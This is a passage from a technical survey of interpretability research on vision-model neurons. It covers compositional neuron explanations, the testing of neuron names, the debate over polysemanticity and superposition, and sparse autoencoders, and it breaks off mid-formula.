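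There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. The program scores each label on its own and keeps the best ten. It extends each of these with every other label and each operator, keeps the best ten results, and repeats this until it reaches the maximum length. For neuron 106, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rose to 0.12 with three labels and 0.17 with ten. The longest formula lists pitches, courts and baseball fields and excludes football fields, so the neuron seems to detect sports grounds in general, which few people would have guessed from "bullring" alone.

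Across all the neurons, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten, then levelled off. Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 neurons and judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were polysemantic, for reasons that researchers still debate. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as kinds of tower. Another 10 detected a narrower version of a Broden concept, such as water that isn't blue. The remaining 28 responded to something the inspectors could recognise, but the words in their formulas did not obviously have it in common.

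A formula is more convincing if it predicts how the network will behave on an altered image. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the category "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto", as did the answers of several other networks trained on the same scenes. A neuron that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the network's answer from "corridor" to "clean room", though this did not work on the other networks. The igloo edit worked fairly reliably across sizes and positions, while a similar edit with a fire escape was less reliable. These cases were hand-picked, so they show that a formula can predict a mistake, but not how often it would.

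### Higher scores and better explanations

The rise in IoU with formula length is weaker evidence than it looks. A search that allows ten labels also allows one, so its best possible score can't be lower than that of a single label. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) point out in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* that the highest achievable IoU would approach 1 if formula length were unlimited. With enough labels, a formula can pick out almost any set of pixels, even pixels that have nothing in common.

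*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) compared single labels with three-label formulas on several measures. The average IoU, which the search maximises, rose from 0.05 for single labels to 0.08 for formulas. On average, the formulas scored about the same or slightly worse on two measures that the search does not use. The share of the neuron's mask that lay within the labelled area was 14% for single labels and 15% for formulas. When everything in the image except the labelled area was hidden, the similarity between the neuron's new and original activations was 0.62 for single labels and 0.57 for formulas.

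The same study extended the formulas to weaker activations, whereas Network Dissection uses only the strongest 0.5% of each neuron's activations. La Rosa and colleagues sorted each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges by strength and searched for a separate formula for each range. Some neurons became more specific as their activations rose. Neuron 455, for example, responded to streets in narrower contexts at higher activations.

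The weakest activations had the highest average IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the strongest. But the formulas for the weakest activations were mostly like "black OR blue OR grey". The search produced the same kind of formula for networks that had never been trained, so these are its default results when activations are random. In the ResNet-18, 93% of the weakest ranges had such a default formula, and none of the strongest ranges did. A formula with an IoU of 0.27 can therefore be less informative than one with an IoU of 0.09, so it is risky to compare scores across masks of very different sizes.

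About 85% of 128 sampled neurons were polysemantic, responding to unrelated things in at least one of the five ranges. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they considered only the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective and the numbers only indicative. Still, a catalogue entry that describes a neuron's strongest activations will often be wrong about its moderate ones.

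The scores may also be low because beam search misses the best formulas. It can't revisit early choices, so it may miss a label that scores poorly alone but works well in combination. La Rosa and Gilpin solved this with a search guaranteed to find the best formula of a given length. For each unfinished formula, the search calculates the highest and lowest IoU that any extension could reach. It discards the formula if its highest possible IoU is below one that another formula is sure to reach. With Broden's overlapping labels, the search took about 96 minutes per neuron.

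Beam search missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. But where the two searches disagreed, the average IoU rose only from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the DenseNet. Better searching won't fix the low scores, so the problem must lie in the labels, the short formulas, the threshold or the neurons themselves.

The guaranteed search also found formulas that differ in meaning but score the same. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The images contain no ball pits in dining rooms, so they cannot be used to test this. The guaranteed search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but does not imply that the neuron ignores them. Anyone treating either formula as a rule the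 network follows would need to test it on new images of ball pits in dining rooms.

### Names in free text

*CoSy* (2024) notes that the formula method requires image outlines drawn by people, which are expensive, and works mainly for convolutional networks. Other researchers have tried to name neurons without these outlines. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presented MILAN, a model that writes a short phrase for each neuron. According to *DeViL* (2023), MILAN was trained on more than 50,000 human-written descriptions of the image regions that most activated various neurons, using the top 15 images for each neuron.

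MILAN's phrases are often, but not always, close to what a person wrote. It described one neuron as "dog noses" where a person had written "noses", and another as "grass" where a person had written "green animals and plants". *DeViL* scored MILAN and two newer captioning systems on how closely their phrases matched human ones, and the newer systems did slightly better, at about 0.38 against MILAN's 0.36. These scores measure only how similarly a system and a person describe the top images. If those images are misleading, both will probably make the same mistake.

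*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) replaces human labels with CLIP, a model trained to match captions to pictures. CLIP scores how well each word on a list fits each image. The method then records the neuron's average activation on each image and picks the word whose scores are most similar to those activations. Nobody has to outline concepts in the images, so the list can be any length. However, the method can only pick words on the list, and a word's scores are only sensible if CLIP recognises the concept.

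More recent work uses language models to name neurons and features. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), one model writes an explanation of a neuron and another uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activations. This resembles the test of understanding an entry by prediction, with a model in place of the person. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a language model names features from sparse autoencoders after reading captions of small image patches, each listed with an activation from 0 to 10. One feature had an activation of 5 for a patch of grass and 6 for a patch of cloudy sky. Because the language model works only from the captions, it is unlikely to name a visual property that they leave out.

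Agents can go further by testing their own guesses. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that finds and explains features, then repeatedly tests and refines its guesses. That system studies language models, but an agent called MAIA has done similar work on vision models since 2024. An agent that can test new images could in principle distinguish the two ball-pit formulas, which no search through a fixed set of images can do.

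### Testing the names

A neuron's name is only as reliable as the test used to check it, and many common tests are poor. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), puts 18 ways of scoring a name into one framework. Each compares the neuron's activations on a set of inputs with labels showing which inputs contain the concept. In the paper's example, a neuron responds only to the three pets among images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Scoring a name by the share of activating images that fit it gives both "pet" and "animal" a perfect score. Scoring by the share of images fitting the name that activate the neuron gives both "pet" and "dog" a perfect score. IoU gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

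Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two sanity checks for measures that score how well a concept name fits a neuron. The first randomly deletes half of a correct name's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The second adds random labels to the original set until it doubles in size, which makes the concept too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. They ran these checks on neurons from vision and language models. For neurons whose function is known, they also tested whether each measure scores correct names higher than wrong ones.

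| Measure | Detects half the labels missing | Detects twice the labels | Ranking of known neurons (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top images that fit the name | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation on top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation on all images | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

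The most common test, in which people see the top images and judge whether the name fits, never detected that a concept was too broad. Network Dissection used this kind of test to check its labels with human raters, so the 71% acceptance rate is weak evidence about whether those labels are too general. The second measure in the table fails because half of its images strongly activate the neuron. MAIA's evaluation applied a version of the third measure to generated images, and this kind of test tends to favour names that are too narrow.

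Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of these failures to rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a measure that mostly rewards correct "no" answers will barely change when the number of images labelled with that concept doubles. Rarity also matters in current practice. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) writes one description from a feature's top five samples and checks it on other positive samples and on random negatives. Its score, F1, passes both sanity checks when computed on a full set of images. But if a feature detects dogs' snouts and its description is "dogs", random negatives will rarely include a dog, so the error could easily go unnoticed.

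Passing both checks is a minimum requirement. IoU passes them, even though long formulas can inflate it and default formulas can score highly. Oikarinen and colleagues also advise testing a name on images that were not used to choose it. This matters most for formulas, because a search through billions of candidates is likely to find some that fit by chance.

### Features without a label

If a neuron reliably detects something that people understand but Broden doesn't label, Network Dissection will give it a low score or a misleading label, and the formula search will return a string of loosely related words. For example, Mu and Andreas found a neuron whose formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", makes it look polysemantic. The images show that it detects vertical rails, which have no label in Broden. Of the 128 neurons they inspected, 28 (22%) were of this kind. Only a person looking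 at the images could tell these neurons apart from ones that respond to unrelated things.

The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 would probably also score low, because nobody would have put "fine detail on one side, smooth on the other" on a list of concepts beforehand. A neuron can therefore score low either because nobody could understand it or because the list has no label for it, so the number of matched concepts probably underestimates how many features people could understand.

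A concept list made for other images can be misleading. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, studied a ResNet-50 trained only to tell bird species apart. When they used labelled photographs of everyday scenes, some of its neurons matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.33 and "car" with 0.22. These scores are excellent by the usual standard, but neither concept is relevant to the network's task.

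Their solution is to let the user write the list. A segmentation model then outlines whatever the listed words name in the images, and the formula search runs on those outlines. On scene photographs, this gave scores similar to those from human outlines. For the bird network, the words could include species and colours. When 100 people rated the relevance of the concepts from 1 to 5, these formulas averaged 4.3, compared with 1.5 for formulas based on the everyday scenes.

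The choice of outlines still affects the names. For the strongest activations of the scene network, formulas from human and automatic outlines shared only 56% of their labels. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" against "video player", while others arose because neither approach had a label for the pattern that the images shared. La Rosa and Gilpin noticed that one neuron labelled with words for brand names seemed to respond to shop windows. When they added "shop window" as a concept, the search selected it, and the IoU rose. The search would not have selected a wrong concept. But it could not have found "shop window" without their addition, and the segmentation model they used still can't outline many patterns that have no common name.

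## Why some neurons respond to unrelated things

The best-known obstacle to a neuron-by-neuron catalogue is neuron 55 in module 4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wrote that they didn't think it was detecting some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because feature visualization produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing in common that they could see. An entry such as "cat face, cat leg or car front" is easy to read, but readers can't use it to predict whether a fox or a bus will also activate the neuron.

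*Zoom In* also described a circuit that seemed to create such a mixture. The signal from the car detector in module 4c seemed to spread, in the next module, over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so it was very unlikely to be mixing them because it couldn't tell them apart. Olah and colleagues suggested that this mixing, which they called superposition, saves neurons. A car and a dog rarely appear in the same spot, so a later layer could still distinguish them by the pattern across all the neurons involved.

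### Packing features into too few neurons

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* points out that if each neuron represents one concept, 1,000 neurons can represent at most 1,000 concepts. A network could get past that limit by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. But if there are more concepts than neurons, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so an active concept will slightly change the readings of others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built very small networks to find out when training produces this arrangement.

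The input to their toy network is a list of $n$ numbers, each standing for an invented feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\max(0,\;W^{\top}h+b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that feature $i$ gets in the hidden layer. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the loss

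$$L=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Writing out one rebuilt number shows where the trouble comes from:

$$x_i'=\max\Big(0,\;\lVert W_i\rVert^2x_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j+b_i\Big).$$

The sum in the middle is interference from the other features. It vanishes if their directions are perpendicular to $W_i$ or if the other features are absent. Negative interference on an absent feature also causes no error, because the network sets negative totals to zero.

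In the smallest case, a network has one hidden number for two equally important features. It can store only the first feature and always guess the average for the second, or it can store both in opposite directions, so that $h=x_1-x_2$. If only one feature is present, the second option recovers both values exactly. If both are present, with $x_1=0.8$ and $x_2=0.3$, then $h=0.5$ and the network returns 0.5 and 0, each 0.3 too low. If a feature is present with probability $p=1-S$, the expected loss is $p/3-p^2/4$ for the first option and $p^2/3$ for the second.

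| Chance that each feature is present | Loss when storing one | Loss when storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Storing both features is the better of these two options whenever $p$ is below 4/7. This is because the error from leaving a feature out shrinks roughly in proportion to $p$, while the error from interference shrinks with $p^2$, since interference arises only when both features are present.

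Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off in trained networks. In one example, a network had to fit five features of decreasing importance into two hidden numbers. When every feature was always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. A variant of the network turned negative hidden numbers into zero, which makes them behave like neurons. In that variant, common features tended to have a neuron each, and as features became rarer, more neurons responded to several features.

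Toy-model experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, and under what conditions, but they can't show that InceptionV1 contains any. In the basic toy model, the researchers chose the features in advance and made them independent of each other, whereas the features of photographs are related in many ways, and nobody has a list of them.

### How many directions fit

The pentagon gains only three extra features, but the possible gain grows very quickly with the number of neurons. Call two directions nearly perpendicular if the cosine of the angle between them is at most some small number $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. For two random directions in $d$ dimensions, the chance of failing this is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among $N$ random directions there are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of failing pairs is less than $N^2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$.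 If that is no more than one, some choice of directions must have no failing pairs at all. At least this many directions therefore fit:

$$N= e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}.$$

Module 4e has 832 channels. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, which allows angles between about 75.5 and 104.5 degrees, the formula gives $e^{13}$, or roughly 442,000 directions, more than 500 for every neuron. But with a stricter tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.1$, it guarantees only eight, which is useless because 832 exactly perpendicular directions are available. The calculation also lets directions point anywhere, while activations in InceptionV1 are never negative, so fewer directions fit in the actual module.

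Superposition could give a layer a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of features only if each image uses a small part of it, because active features interfere with one another. Two random directions in 832 dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{832}$, or about 0.035. If $k$ other features are fully active, their interference with a given feature typically adds up to about $\sqrt{k/832}$. For 20 active features this is 0.16, which a threshold could filter out. For 400 it is 0.69, nearly as large as the signal from a feature that is present.

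### Mixed neurons without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. This can happen even when the layer has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents only fur and glass. If the first neuron computes fur plus glass and the second computes fur minus glass, the first is polysemantic even though the two features have perpendicular directions. The random rotations that Bau and colleagues applied to AlexNet had a similar effect, since they mixed the neurons without adding features.

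Chance is another possible cause. A neuron may start training with random weights that lean slightly towards two unrelated features, and training may then strengthen both connections. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023) that this can happen in small networks even when there are enough neurons for every feature. If 400 features each settled at random on one of 832 neurons, for example, about 96 pairs of features would share a neuron.

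The mixture may also exist only in the description, as with Mu and Andreas's detector of vertical rails, or only in a synthesized image.

Curve detectors also respond weakly to things other than curves, such as edges and angles, but *Curve Detectors* explains these responses as a natural extension of the way the network detects curves. Nobody would call these neurons polysemantic. The cat-and-car neuron would be similar if someone found a property that connects cats with cars.

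### Cammarata's rereading

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and led the work on curve detectors, now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He makes the case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the AI startup Goodfire, which he describes as informal and a working hypothesis. He blames the confusion on two ordinary problems: the network's old design made its later layers learn badly, and weak tools made those layers look even worse.

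On this account the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. It also responds to foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat, according to 高 (2026) in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Cammarata's team reached this reading partly by tuning feature visualization so that the synthesized images activated the network along the same paths as real photographs. They also found that round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, lower the neuron's value the most. On this view, the whiskers in the older pictures came from the search for the strongest activation. ImageNet is full of cats and dogs, so adding bits of them is an easy way to raise almost any activation.

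The criticism of the old pictures is plausible and fits what Geirhos and colleagues found about synthesized images in later layers. The V-shape hypothesis needs more support, because V shapes are common in photographs and someone looking for a shared element in varied images will usually find one. It also has to account for cat legs, which were on the original list. The round images help by providing a second prediction to test, but they concern the neuron's value before the network sets negative totals to zero. After that step, the neuron may pass the same value to later layers for a ball as for a blank wall.

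The best test would adapt the one that worked for curves by drawing plain Vs at many angles and sizes, without fur or metal, and checking whether they activate the neuron strongly. If they do, photographs of cat faces with the ears hidden and of flat-fronted vans should activate it less.

Cammarata also reads the dog-and-car circuit differently. Cammarata reports that the team used automated agents to trace signals through the circuit, switched off parts of it, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera. ImageNet has far more dogs than cars, so the search used in feature visualization tended to settle on a dog. The car signal passes through these neurons and later branches into circuits for classifying cars and circuits for classifying dogs.

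If so, the neurons mix cars and dogs because the two really do share a pose. The essay also makes a separate objection to the older reading. If the network were storing the car feature across dog neurons, some later neuron would have to recover it from their combined activity, but Cammarata writes that "nothing reads that combination". Cammarata also says that this was the only such circuit that Olah or Cammarata ever showed, and knows of no published second example. That removes one of the main pieces of direct evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, but it doesn't affect the toy model or rule out superposition elsewhere in the network.

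### Neurons that branch out

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that starts with one thing comes to respond to related things during training, and then to things related to those. In 高's illustration, a neuron first detects rapeseed flowers. It then comes to respond to other yellow or round things, to dogs that run in the flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would find the neuron baffling. The essay's own example comes from a language model, where a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

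Recursive generalization differs from superposition in that each new response is close to one the neuron already had. In superposition, features can share a neuron because they rarely occur together, and many other groupings would have worked about as well, so their grouping is almost no evidence of what they mean.

This idea could easily become impossible to refute, because anyone with some imagination can link most pairs of things in three or four steps. It can be tested by watching the responses appear during training, since a neuron's response to broccoli should appear after its responses to the things that supposedly led to it. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 design, which again produced messy late layers, and followed the least legible neurons. The essay reports that they grew into "reasonable, adjacent territory". In a stricter test, observers would judge which responses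 are adjacent without knowing which ones the neuron had acquired, with random pairs mixed in for comparison.

### Retraining with a modern design

For the essay, Cammarata updated InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and kept the model size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, is an example of a modern architecture.

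Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that they were broadly interpretable at every size. The small ones had coarser concepts, so one neuron might respond to many kinds of car where a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars.

A more extreme test used module 3b, which originally has 480 neurons, including the ten curve detectors. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, which would let information bypass a module, so everything has to pass through these neurons. Cammarata cut the module to 10 neurons and retrained the network from scratch. He reports that all ten were interpretable and that each covered more ground than before. One neuron for curves and rings replaced the ten curve detectors, and two others together detected many kinds of circle.

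How much the 99–100% figure means depends on what counts as "easily interpretable". The essay discusses this for its audit of a language model, where the share of neurons with one main job changes with how far one goes into weak activations and what one counts as "one thing". Cammarata treats any single cleanliness score as a rough guide and says the exact number matters less than why things share a neuron. According to 高, when Cammarata was asked online whether cleanliness could become a formal measure, he replied that this wouldn't be hard and suggested controlling activations, switching off connections and probing for blind spots.

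A catalogue that named neurons only by their strongest images would leave their moderate activations unexplained. If observers can predict a layer's activations on new photographs, that layer nearly meets the first condition for a catalogue.

The retraining suggests that a network of the same size, trained on the same images, doesn't have to mix unrelated things in the neurons of its last layer. Whatever the standard, this greatly weakens the common earlier argument that the mixing happened because the network had run out of neurons.

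It is less clear that the smaller networks count against superposition in general, because the toy model can also produce coarser concepts. When Elhage and colleagues gave it features that tended to occur together, it sometimes stored what a pair had in common and dropped the difference, which is roughly what a single neuron for many kinds of car does. The 10-neuron module is also a weak test because superposition is useful when features are rare and there are many dimensions. The theory therefore predicts much less packing in this small module, where curves and circles are common, than in a wide layer of rare features. With $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the formula above guarantees only a single direction.

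### Replies to the essay

高 quotes an OpenAI researcher known as roon calling the essay an important moment in the history of science. But Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of the field, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. *Media Monitor* (2026), an earlier summary of the same reporting, includes two harsher replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay hardly more than a hunch that leaves the basic problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks the field understands under 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models, and that the essay misleads the public about the field's progress.

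Hilton's figure is for the largest current models, and a small image classifier could be almost fully interpretable without changing that figure much. Potts's remark applies more directly. "Hunch" seems a fair word for recursive generalization as a general law of neural networks, but less so for the retraining, which other researchers can repeat. None of the three remarks contradicts the claim that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V. Cammarata has conceded that some readers took the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

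Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, inneratom-ai (2026) compared 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to keep their predictions nearly unchanged, but usually need more neurons for each word or word fragment. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000.

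### Two kinds of catalogue

If superposition is common, the vocabulary should list directions in activation space rather than neurons. This list would still be finite, but it could have many times more entries than the model has neurons, and finding them would require a tool such as a sparse autoencoder. The entries would also interfere with each other, so a rule such as "windows above wheels" would hold only approximately and would fail more often in crowded images, where many features are active.

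If Cammarata is right, InceptionV1's channels are themselves the list of features, so there is no risk that a second extraction will give a different list. The harder task is describing them. "V shape" and "faces the camera" are short enough, but a neuron that has branched out from rapeseed to broccoli needs a description that traces how one concept led to another, and this will get longer as it covers weaker activations. Such a neuron is also hard to turn into a yes-or-no predicate, because a high threshold might pick out only the flowers, while a low one would include the dogs. The size of the network would also determine how fine the concepts are, so there would be no single number of features for cars.

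Both accounts may be partly true. Each neuron in a layer could have one clear main role while faint patterns across many neurons represent rarer features. Studying neurons one at a time would miss those patterns.

In the dog-and-car circuit, researchers could compare how the supposed dog neurons in the module after 4c respond to cars facing the camera and cars in profile, using photographs that activate the 4c car detector equally strongly. If those neurons store the car feature, they should respond about equally to both groups. If they detect pose, they should respond to the cars facing the camera, and to a bus or an owl seen from the front, but hardly at all to the cars in profile.

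Deciding between the accounts more generally would require a network whose features are known beforehand. One could add, say, 40 rare artificial markings to the training images, give each its own label, have every pair appear together equally often, and leave a late layer with too few neurons for each marking to have its own. Only some of the markings should resemble each other. After training the network many times from different random starts, one would check which markings share a neuron. If the packing is arbitrary, a marking that shares its neuron with one other should have the same partner in a second run only about 1 time in 39. If neurons come to respond to more things by generalization, similar markings should share a neuron in run after run.

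## Extracting features with sparse autoencoders, and what they leave out

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features spread across many neurons. An SAE rebuilds a layer's activations from a learned list of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. The difference between the original and rebuilt activations shows how much the list leaves out.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

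An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Its input $h$ is the list of $n$ activations at one position in one layer. The encoder converts $h$ into a longer list $z$ of $m$ numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder uses $z$ to rebuild $h$:

$$z=\max\big(0,\;W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat h=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}z_i\,d_i.$$

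The directions $d_1,\dots,d_m$ make up the dictionary, and $z_i$ is the activation of entry $i$. Training adjusts the weights and directions to minimise

$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, increases the loss when entries are active. Without it, an SAE with more entries than neurons could copy the activations perfectly, and its entries wouldn't have to mean anything. A TopK SAE replaces the penalty with a hard limit by keeping the $k$ largest values of $z$ and setting the rest to zero.

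Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three features (windows, wheels and fur) in directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,\;0),\qquad d_2=(-0.5,\;0.87),\qquad d_3=(-0.5,\;-0.87).$$

A patch that shows only wheels, at strength 1, gives the activations (−0.5, 0.87). The first neuron doesn't distinguish wheels from fur, since its value is −0.5 for both. An SAE can separate them if it has learned the three directions and also uses them in its encoder, with the constants $b$ at zero. For each direction, the encoder multiplies the activations by the matching entries of the direction and adds up the products, which gives −0.5 for windows, 1 for wheels and −0.5 for fur. It then sets the negative values to zero, which leaves only wheels, and the decoder rebuilds the activations exactly.

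If windows and wheels are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the encoder gives 0.5 for each feature instead of 1. The rebuilt activations point in the right direction but are half as long, so the squared error is a quarter of the original squared length. A TopK SAE with $k=1$ has to drop one of the two features, which raises the squared error to three quarters.

A spare fourth entry could lower the loss while making the dictionary less informative. If it pointed along (0.5, 0.87), it would reconstruct the pair exactly with a penalty of $\lambda$, instead of the $2\lambda$ needed with separate entries. Training can therefore produce a single entry for two things that often appear together, such as windows and wheels. That entry would obscure that the layer represents the parts separately, even though it might look like a good car feature.

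The sparsity penalty also causes some reconstruction error by itself, even when the dictionary is perfect. For one feature of strength 1, an activation of $z$ gives a loss of $(1-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at $z=1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the activation is 0.9, and the squared error is 1% of the feature's squared length.

### What the entries detect

InceptionV1's curve detectors were a natural test case because the ten neurons in the hand-made catalogue left gaps in the angles they covered. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the five layers that the catalogue covers. In module 3b, Gorton used only the branch with 5 × 5 filters, where most of the curve detectors are, and gave the dictionary eight entries per channel. On drawn curves, some entries closely matched the known curve neurons, and others filled several of the gaps.

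The SAEs also split up some neurons that had been hard to describe. Neuron 44 in the second layer, which Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorise, split into entries for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabor patterns. A neuron in 3b that responds to curves at two very different angles split into one entry for each curve and a third for both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a higher penalty. The strongest activation of the combined entry fell, and those of the single-curve entries rose. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the list depends on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. The results show that the hand-made catalogue was incomplete, but Gorton presents them as examples and gives no reconstruction figures, so they don't establish that the new catalogue is complete.

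*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, for CLIP, SAE entries are more likely than neurons to have a single meaning. It scores an entry by the similarity of the images that activate it, giving more weight to stronger activations.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used the tree that organises ImageNet's categories to look for entries in DINOv2 with general meanings. For each entry, they found the smallest branch of the tree containing all the categories that activate it. The entry's coverage is the share of that branch's categories that activate it. For example, an entry active for grey whales and killer whales, the only whales among the 1,000 categories, has a coverage of 1. If it were also active for dugongs, the smallest branch would be aquatic mammals,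 which includes the sea lion, and coverage would fall to 3/4.

Across all 40 layers, 479 of the 491,520 entries, or about one in a thousand, had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the model's 61,440 neurons. Entries in a late layer matched groups such as sharks and rays, woodwind instruments and warships. Many of the entries with lower coverage may have clear meanings that don't follow ImageNet's tree, such as colours or poses.

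### How much of the activations an SAE rebuilds

The most common measure of completeness is the fraction of variance unexplained. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports it for SAEs with about 30 active entries per token on 12 vision transformers. It ranges from 0.030 for the base-size SigLIP 2, a model trained on images and text, to 0.215 for the base-size DeiT3, an image classifier. It is 0.039 for the base-size DINOv2 and 0.099 for CLIP with 16-pixel patches.

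The DINOv2 figure overstates how completely the dictionary describes most tokens. In the same table, the average cosine between true and rebuilt activations is 0.911, and a token with that cosine is missing at least $1-0.911^2$, or 17%, of its squared length. The two figures can differ this much because some tokens have unusually large activations, and the SAE leaves only 0.1% of their variance unexplained. Large activations count heavily in a total of squares, so they mask the larger errors on ordinary patches.

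A low error is also uninformative unless we know how many active entries the SAE used to reach it. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) released more than 80 SAEs for CLIP and DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2. In the middle layers of CLIP, several of them explain about 98% of the variance but use 1,500 to 2,000 active entries per token. Each token has only 768 activations, so the SAE's description is longer than the original. In one set of SAEs for image patches, the SAE for layer 9 explains 99% of the variance with 855 active entries, while the one for layer 10, trained with a much higher penalty, explains 72% with 89.

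SAEs for language models usually need far fewer active entries, about 12 to 74 per token in GPT-2 Small. Joseph and colleagues suggest that images may contain more information per token, since their CLIP model divides an image into only about 50 patches. They also suggest that training methods designed for text work poorly on images. The *Beyond Semantics* result for CLIP, with 30 active entries and a tenth of the variance unexplained, fits both ideas because it came from patches a quarter of the size and a different training run.

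Increasing the number of active entries seems to shrink an SAE's residual more than enlarging the dictionary does. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) lists the residuals left by SAEs on CLIP's final embeddings. For one CLIP model, a dictionary of 8,192 entries with 32 active left a residual of 0.33. Doubling the number of active entries reduced it to 0.27, while doubling the dictionary reduced it only to 0.31. Images left larger residuals than captions in every CLIP model shown, so a feature list that works for the text half of CLIP may be less complete for the image half.

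### Whether the model still works

To test behaviour, researchers compare the model's original loss with its loss when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction. The loss here is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. They often report the result as loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}},$$

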